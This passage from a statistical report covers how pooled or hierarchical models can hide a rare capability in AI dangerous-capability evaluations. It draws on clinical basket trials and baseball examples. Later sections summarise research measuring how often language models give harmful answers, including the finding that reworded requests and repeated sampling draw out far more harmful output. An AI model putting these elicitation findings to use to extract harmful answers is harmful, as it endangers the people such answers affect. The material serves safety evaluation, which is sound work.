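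Pooling can hide the one type that responds to the drug. Suppose the results for four types are 2 responses in 20 patients, 2 in 20, 1 in 10 and 5 in 10, or 10 in 60 overall. If μ is set to the overall rate of 16.7% and r is fixed at 100, the estimate for the last type is 19.7%, although half its patients responded. If the researchers require an estimate above 20% to continue, they will drop the drug for the patients it helps.

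Four types are too few for the data to determine r reliably, because they give little information about how much types vary. Freidlin and Korn questioned the value of pooling for this reason in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*. They found that with ten or fewer subgroups, the data contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. The hierarchical model then classified the drug as effective in unresponsive subgroups substantially more often than it should have. Twenty tasks give somewhat more information about this variation than ten tumour types, but not when every attempt has failed, as in case A.

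#### The exchangeable-or-not model

In 2016, Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a compromise in which each tumour type belongs to a common population with some probability and otherwise has its own prior. The results update this probability. *An adaptive phase II basket trial design* (2017) explains that types that seemed similar at the outset may turn out to differ, and types that seemed different may turn out to be similar. The model can also include more than one population.

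Wojciekowski (2022), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, repeated the original simulations and got error rates within one percentage point of the published ones. The simulated trials had two types with 20 patients each and two with 10. Each type had a 50% prior probability of belonging to neither of two populations, which were centred on response rates of about 10% and 30%, and a 25% probability of belonging to each. A type continued only if its estimated response rate was above 20% and the posterior probability that its true rate exceeded 10% was high enough (90% for the larger types, 80% for the smaller).

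| True response rates | How often the trial continued with each type |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 5%, 5%, 8%, 8% |
| 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 10%, 69%, 68% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 50% | 7%, 7%, 15%, 95% |

When only one type was highly responsive, the model hardly ever missed it, and its average estimate was 46.7%, close to the true 50%. However, the chance of wrongly continuing with the other small type almost doubled, from 8% to 15%. The model was also much less reliable for moderately responsive types, and missed each of the two with a true rate of 30% in almost a third of trials.

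Wrongly continuing with a drug wastes time and exposes patients to a useless treatment, so trial designers try hard to limit this error. In an inability argument, the equivalent error is only a false alarm about what the model can do.

### Predictors and task families

When tasks differ in known ways, the simplest fix is to replace the common mean with one that depends on features of the task, as in beta-binomial regression. If the feature is the time a task takes a human expert, the estimate for a ten-minute task moves towards the rate predicted for ten-minute tasks. Such models corrected most of the error for small hospitals.

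But that correction used data from thousands of hospitals. With twenty tasks, the evaluator can estimate the effect of one or two features at best. In case B, all the evidence about the effect of difficulty comes from the one task with successes. If that task happens to be labelled "hard", the fit may imply that the system does better on harder tasks. In case A, the data contain no information about the effect of difficulty, so the estimate depends entirely on the prior. How hard a task is for people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system.

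The evaluator should choose the feature before the test and make sure that the results can't influence it. The number of attempts at a task would be a poor choice if the evaluator stopped testing each task as soon as the system solved it, because the tasks with few attempts would then be the ones with early successes. A hospital's current patient numbers have the same problem, since they may reflect its past quality.

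#### Separate populations

An evaluator can also give each family of tasks, such as cryptography or web security, its own μ and r. Results on cryptography tasks then have no effect on the estimates for web security tasks. If the system is unusually good at one family, its results there are not averaged with the rest. Separate parameters also account for skills that tasks share, if the families match those skills.

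Treating families separately leaves fewer tasks for estimating each one. Suppose that tasks are all-or-nothing and that the share of solvable tasks has a uniform prior. After case A, the chance that the system can solve at least one of five new tasks is 5/26, or 19%, if all twenty tasks come from one population. If the evaluator relies only on the five tasks in the same family, the chance is 5/11, or 45%. Nested models, like the one chosen for Cybench and InterCode, reduce this problem by letting results from other families slightly influence each family's estimate. But an evaluator with three or four families will have even less evidence about how much families differ than about how much tasks differ.

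Sometimes the right families are not obvious. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations* (2012) introduces a model for disease subtypes that are not exchangeable beforehand. The model assigns probabilities to different ways of grouping the subtypes. For AI tasks, this would avoid committing to one classification, but the data can inform the grouping only if results differ between tasks. If every task has ten failures, the grouping comes from the prior.

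### A chance that each task stands outside

The exchangeable-or-not model has a simple beta-binomial version. With probability 1 − h, a task's rate comes from the common population. With probability h, the task stands outside and has a flat prior. Bayes' rule gives the updated odds:

odds of standing outside = h/(1 − h) × P(y | flat prior)/P(y | population).

In case B, suppose the population has a mean of 1.5% and r = 50, the values that earlier reduced the estimate for the task with 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6.3%. If the task belongs to this population, three successes have a probability of 0.20%. If it is outside the population, the flat prior makes every number of successes from 0 to 10 equally likely, so the probability is 1/11, or 9.1%. Observing three successes therefore multiplies the odds that the task is outside by 45. For a task with no successes, the probabilities are 87%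 and 9.1%, which divides the odds by almost 10.

| Prior chance of standing outside | 3 of 10: chance afterwards | 3 of 10: estimated rate | 3 of 10: upper bound | 0 of 10: chance afterwards | 0 of 10: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 12% | 0% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 31% | 14.7% | 47% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 83% | 28.8% | 55% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 32.7% | 56% | 9.5% | 6.9% |

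Even a 1% prior chance of standing outside raises the upper bound for the successful task from 12% to 47%. With a 10% chance, the estimate is 28.8%, close to the observed 30%. The evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which task will be the exception, and the model still shrinks ordinary tasks. (A population with a heavier tail has a similar effect.)

The repair works best when a task's successes clearly set it apart from the population. A single success in ten attempts has a probability of 11% under this population and 9.1% under the flat prior, so it hardly changes the odds that the task belongs to the population. The evaluator also has to choose h and the separate prior, and a flat prior may not suit every task.

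Setting one dangerous task apart can also make the others look safer than before. The table keeps the population fixed, but in a full analysis the model also estimates μ and r. If it places the successful task outside the population, it must estimate them from the other nineteen tasks, none of which has a success. The estimated population mean then falls, and the results again depend on the hyperprior, as they do whenever the data are all zeros.

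#### Tasks that stay silent

Suppose that one of the nineteen tasks without successes has a true success rate of 20%. With h = 50%, the model assigns this task a 9.5% chance of standing outside, the same as for every impossible task with ten failures. The expected number of the nineteen standing outside is about 1.8, but the model cannot identify which ones.

No version of the model can distinguish between two tasks with the same ten failures from these results alone, because their likelihoods are the same at every possible success rate. Adding a predictor or dividing the tasks into families can single out the task that looks easier, but only by using what the evaluator already knew.

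The exchangeable-or-not model can widen the bound to allow for an exception that the results don't reveal. In case A, with the same population and flat prior, the bound on the highest of the twenty tested rates is 8.6% if no task can be an exception, 13% if each task has a 10% chance of being one, and 28% if each has a 50% chance. The evaluator has to choose among these three values of h, because the 200 failures contain almost no information about how often a task would be an exception.

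## How the assumed tail changes the bound

An evaluator who uses the exchangeable-or-not model has to decide how often exceptional tasks occur. Choosing any other population distribution involves the same decision, because the distribution's upper tail determines what share of tasks have success rates far above the average. People often make this decision without noticing when they pick a beta or a normal distribution. For untested tasks, the decision can move the upper bound from 6% to nearly 100%.

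### Two populations with a mean of 1%

Suppose one evaluator assumes that success rates across tasks follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution. A colleague assumes that the system's success rate is zero on 98% of tasks and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the other 2%. Both distributions have a mean success rate of 1%.

Under Beta(1, 99), a task has a success rate above 30% with probability 0.7^99, or about 5 × 10^−16, so the chance that at least one of twenty new tasks does is about 10^−14. In the colleague's population, 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% of tasks have rates above 30%, so the chance for twenty new tasks is 1 − 0.986^20, or 25%. The earlier formula for untested tasks gives a 95% upper bound on the highest of the twenty rates of 5.8% for the evaluator and 87% for the colleague.

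Case A can't settle the disagreement in the evaluator's favour, because its 200 failures are almost five times as likely under the colleague's population, which has the much higher bound. Their probability is 69% under that population and 15% under Beta(1, 99).

For the tasks already tested, the order of the 95% bounds is reversed. After ten failures, a task in the colleague's population has a 0.19% chance of being solvable, and the chance that any of the twenty is solvable is 3.6%. Since this is less than 5%, the colleague's 95% upper bound on the highest tested rate is exactly zero, compared with 5.3% under the evaluator's Beta(1, 99). But at 99% probability, the bounds are 11% for the colleague and 6.7% for the evaluator. With a population like the colleague's, a single percentile can be misleading, so it is better to also report the probability that at least one tested task has a rate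 above a level of concern. The probability of a rate above 10% is 1.2% for the colleague and 0.02% for the evaluator.

### Beta, log-odds and mixture tails

Under Beta(1, 99), about three tasks in 100,000 have rates above 10%. Tasks with rates above 20% are at least 100,000 times rarer than that, and tasks with rates above 30% are at least 100,000 times rarer again. A beta population with the same mean but r = 1 has a much thicker tail, and the chance that one of twenty new tasks has a rate above 30% is then 22%, close to the colleague's 25%. But r also determines how the ordinary tasks are spread, and a small r puts nearly all of their rates close to zero. If the ordinary tasks have rates that look fairly similar, the fitted r will tend to be large, and the tail will be thin whether or not exceptional tasks exist.

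A normal distribution on the log-odds scale has the same limitation, because a single standard deviation sets the spread of both the middle and the tail. Its tail also thins out faster and faster. The share of tasks more than four standard deviations above the centre is about 1/700 of the share more than two above it.

A Student-t distribution has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, and lower values give it a heavier tail. With four degrees of freedom, doubling an already large distance from the centre reduces the share of the distribution beyond it by a factor of about 16. With one degree of freedom (a *Cauchy distribution*), the factor is only about two.

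A mixture, such as the colleague's population or the exchangeable-or-not model, has a separate parameter for the share of exceptional tasks, so the evaluator can raise that share without changing the assumptions about ordinary tasks.

The following table compares four populations with the same quartiles. In each, a quarter of tasks have success rates below 0.29% and a quarter have rates above 1.39%, as under Beta(1, 99). The last three populations are defined by distributions of log-odds.

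| Population | Chance that one of 20 new tasks has a rate above 30% | Bound on highest of 20 untested | Bound on highest of 20 tested, after case A | Probability of case A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 10^−14 | 5.8% | 5% | 15% |
| Normal | 0.3% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 16% | 71% | 12% | 8% |
| Cauchy | 70% | Practically 100% | 14% | 3% |

For untested tasks, the assumed shape of the tail determines whether the bound is reassuring or useless. The bounds for tested tasks differ by a factor of less than three, because ten failures at each task make very high success rates unlikely under any population distribution.

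The results of case A are only five times more probable under Beta(1, 99) than under the Cauchy population. Even this difference assumes that both populations are fixed. If the evaluator estimates their centres from the data, the estimate of each centre can fall until 200 failures are unsurprising.

The assumption of a heavy tail also needs justification. In the Cauchy population, the system's success rate is well below 1% on the typical task but above 99% on 2.6% of tasks. That may be reasonable for tasks that depend on a single trick, which the system either has or hasn't learned. It is less plausible for long tasks in which many things can go wrong.

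### Heavier tails for the baseball players

Pericchi and Perez tested heavier tails on the 18 baseball players. On Efron and Morris's transformed scale, they compared a normal population distribution with a Cauchy and a *double exponential*, which has an exponential curve on each side of its centre. In the plug-in fits, all three had the same centre and quartiles.

If the assumed population is normal, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way to the mean, so the movement grows without limit as the observed record gets further from the mean. With a double exponential, the movement levels off, much as it does under the limited-translation rule. With a Cauchy, the movement grows at first and then declines, so the estimate for a sufficiently distant record hardly moves. Near the mean, estimates shrink slightly more under the two heavy-tailed populations than under the normal one.

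Roberto Clemente's average for the rest of the season was 34.6%:

| Population and method | Prediction for Clemente | Mean squared error, all players (thousandths) | 80% interval includes 34.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, plug-in | 29.0% | 1.196 | No |
| Double exponential, plug-in | 30.4% | 1.187 | No |
| Cauchy, plug-in | 31.4% | 1.137 | Yes |
| Normal, full Bayesian | 28.2% | 1.198 | No |
| Double exponential, full Bayesian | 29.8% | 1.168 | No |
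| Cauchy, full Bayesian, prior on the scale | 29.1% | 1.108 | Yes |
| Cauchy, full Bayesian, prior on the squared scale | 30.9% | 1.117 | Yes |

The best heavy-tailed fit had 7% less total error than the standard plug-in fit in the first row. Pericchi and Perez conclude that heavier tails solve or at least reduce the Clemente problem and also lower the overall error.

But the fit with the lowest total error predicted only 29.1% for Clemente, almost the same as the standard fit. About two thirds of its improvement came from moving the estimates for two other players, Thurman Munson and Jay Johnstone, further towards the mean. A lower total error is therefore no evidence that a model estimates the exceptional case better, even when the model has a heavy tail.

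The intervals are more relevant to an upper bound. Only the three Cauchy fits had 80% intervals that included Clemente's later average, and one of these was the fit with the 29.1% prediction. A heavy tail can raise the upper end of an interval even when it barely changes the estimate. This example uses only one interval for one player, so it doesn't measure coverage.

Pericchi and Perez also show that assuming a heavier tail can change an estimate in the same way as changing the penalty for errors. Suppose an evaluator keeps the normal population but multiplies each squared error by the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density at the true value. Errors on players far from the mean then count more, and the best estimate is exactly the posterior mean under the Cauchy population. So an evaluator who cares most about exceptional tasks can justify less shrinkage without believing that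 such tasks are common. This equivalence does not apply to a posterior upper bound, because changing the penalty leaves the posterior probabilities unchanged.

#### What WAIC and leave-one-out scores reward

Pericchi and Perez also compared the fits by WAIC and by leave-one-out cross-validation. The normal population, whose intervals had missed Clemente, did slightly better on both. On WAIC, where lower is better, the plug-in fits scored 52.1 for the normal, 52.4 for the double exponential and 52.5 for the Cauchy. The leave-one-out scores, in the same order, were 52.3, 53.0 and 53.9.

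These differences are much smaller than the scores' standard errors, which are about 3.5 to 4. However, those standard errors apply to each score separately, and all the fits use the same players, so the differences may be more certain than this suggests. The published table also gives identical scores and standard errors for three full Bayesian fits that make different predictions, so some of those entries are probably mistakes.

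Even without mistakes, these scores could not be expected to identify the correct tail, because they add up the quality of the predictions for 18 records and Clemente's is only one of them. His record was also not extreme under the fitted normal model. It was 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 18 records would be at least that high 52% of the time. Nothing in the first 45 attempts showed that the normal tail was too thin. The reason to expect an exception was that Clemente was already known as an outstanding hitter.

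The same caution applies to GAIA, where WAIC favoured Luettgau and colleagues' beta-binomial model. That result is a good reason to use the model for estimating average success rates or predicting results on typical tasks. It is weak evidence about the share of tasks with rates above 30% in a test where the system almost always fails. For an upper bound, the evaluator should choose the tail before the test, by considering what kinds of exceptional task are plausible, and report the bound under both a thin and a heavy tail. If the two bounds lead to different decisions, a slightly better WAIC is not a good enough reason to prefer one.

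### Checking the largest number of successes

An evaluator can at least check whether the fitted model is compatible with the best observed result:

1. Draw μ and r from their posterior distribution.
2. Draw twenty new task rates from the population with these values.
3. Simulate ten attempts at each task and record the largest number of successes.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and calculate how often the simulated number is at least as large as the observed one.

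If this share, called a *p-value*, is very small, the model fits the best task poorly, and its upper tail may be too thin.

The check is much weaker if the evaluator skips step 2 and reuses each task's own posterior rate. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) showed this in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, using a beta-binomial model of deaths after heart surgery on infants at 12 English hospitals. One hospital, in Bristol, had a much higher death rate than the rest. When the simulation reused each hospital's estimated rate, the p-value for the highest death rate was 23%, which would not suggest a problem. The p-value fell to 3% when the simulation drew new hospitals from the fitted population.

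Reusing the rates hides the problem because the estimate for Bristol already reflects the many deaths there, so the simulation reproduces the outlier it is supposed to test.

Bayarri and Castellanos recommend a stricter version, the *partial posterior* check. It removes the information in the highest observed result from the posterior before simulating, to avoid using the same result both to fit the model and to test it. For the hospitals, this gave a p-value that rounds to zero.

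They also simulated data with ten groups whose true means came from a skewed, log-normal population, and fitted a model that assumed a normal one. At the 5% level, the partial posterior check detected the error in 42% of data sets. A check that drew new groups from the fitted population detected it in 6%, and one that reused the groups' own rates never did. With five groups, the figures were 22%, 0% and 0%. Even the best check therefore misses a tail of the wrong shape more than half the time with only five or ten groups.

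A reply, *Comment* (2008), defends posterior predictive checking, which compares real data with data simulated from a fitted model. It points out that drawing new groups is a version of this method, which statisticians had recommended for hierarchical models in 1996. It also favours graphs over single p-values. The two sides disagree about what a p-value should mean, but both support simulating new groups.

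In case B, the largest number of successes on any task is 3. If the evaluator holds μ at 1.5%, twenty new tasks produce a maximum at least this high 35% of the time at r = 1.7, the best-fitting value, but only 4.5% of the time at r = 50 and 1.5% at r = 200. The check therefore casts doubt on the heavily pooled fits, which shrank the estimate for the successful task the most.

Another reply, also called *Comment* (2008), proposes leaving out one group at a time, fitting the model to the others and predicting the missing group. This takes more computing, and testing every group separately increases the risk of a false alarm. In case B, leaving out the successful task also leaves only failures, and the result again depends on the prior. With a uniform prior on μ, the predicted chance of three or more successes at the missing task is 0.009% if the tasks are identical and 4.8% if they are all-or-nothing.

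#### No warning from 200 failures

In case A, the largest number of successes is zero. Every simulated number is at least zero, so the p-value is 100% for any model, however thin its tail.

The evaluator could instead compute how often the simulated maximum is zero. For a fixed population, this is the probability of case A in the table of four populations, which falls from 15% for Beta(1, 99) to 3% for the Cauchy. With a 5% cutoff, the evaluator would keep Beta(1, 99) and reject the Cauchy, which has the heaviest tail. When every attempt has failed, this check can rule out populations that make success too common, but not those that make exceptional tasks too rare.

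### Forecasts of the worst unseen query

To test a tail directly, researchers must be able to measure the maximum after predicting it. Jones and colleagues did this for harmful requests to language models, generating 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, without repeated attempts. They then used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest such probability among many thousands of other queries.

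The researchers first converted each probability, p, to a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. The simpler of their two methods fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. The other used only the ten highest scores and a straight line:

ln(share of queries above a given score) = a × score + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, the researchers extended the line to the score that one query in n would exceed. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They assumed the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately correct far enough into the tail.

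The tail method's forecasts were too low less often than those of the log-normal method, which fits the whole distribution, and they were also closer on average. The average error was 2.4 powers of ten (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method and 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for the tail method. Since 72% of the tail forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

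The gap was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast what *share* of queries would exceed a given probability. The tail method's average error was a factor of 6 to 7. The log-normal method was off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 evaluation queries and about 11,000 with 1,000. More data made its forecasts worse, presumably because most of the extra queries were ordinary, and ordinary queries determine the middle of the distribution but give little information about the tail. An evaluator who assumes a thin-tailed population could have the same problem after adding many ordinary tasks to a test.

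Jones and colleagues assumed that the new queries came from the same source as the old ones, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption. They also gave no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts.

#### Measuring small probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the chance of any harmful answer rather than the chance of one particular answer. To show how much a short test can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests to five language models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next word. After 10,000 samples, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

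To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered one. With 1,000 samples, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples from the original model.

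They then tested predictions for unseen queries, using 7,725 queries made by rewording 309 of the requests 25 times each. They used a random 30% to predict how likely the highest probability among new queries was to exceed various levels, and the remaining 70% to check the predictions. The predictions used the earlier formula for untested tasks, with the observed distribution in place of a beta, so they did not need to assume any shape for the tail. They report that the predictions were reliable.

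The test was easier than predicting results on new kinds of requests. If the researchers split the queries without regard to the original request, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both parts. An observed distribution can't give a probability higher than the highest in the evaluation data. This matters little with thousands of evaluated queries and a similar number of new ones, but would be a serious limitation after a test of twenty tasks.

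Their results also support the earlier warning about using one prompt for every attempt. With 100 samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests. The figure was 61% when the researchers used the most harmful rewording of each request.

### From thousands of queries to twenty tasks

Dangerous-capability tests rarely provide this sort of data. Jones and colleagues could calculate tiny probabilities without observing a success. An agent that breaks into a network takes many steps and receives new information after each one, so its success rate can't be calculated this way. Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's weights, and they tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. They outlined extensions to reasoning models and longer conversations but didn't test them.

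Running more attempts instead would be expensive. Irregular's network challenge cost $40.18 per run, and at that price 10,000 attempts at each of twenty tasks would cost about $8 million. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling, with 100 answers per query. They increased the number of answers to 500 per query for topics where fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer, because their method needs ten usable scores.

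Case A provides no usable scores because a success rate of zero has no finite score. Case B provides only one, and fitting a line requires at least two. Even if all twenty tasks had measurable success rates, the ten highest would make up half the test, so a line through them would describe the upper half of the population more than its tail.
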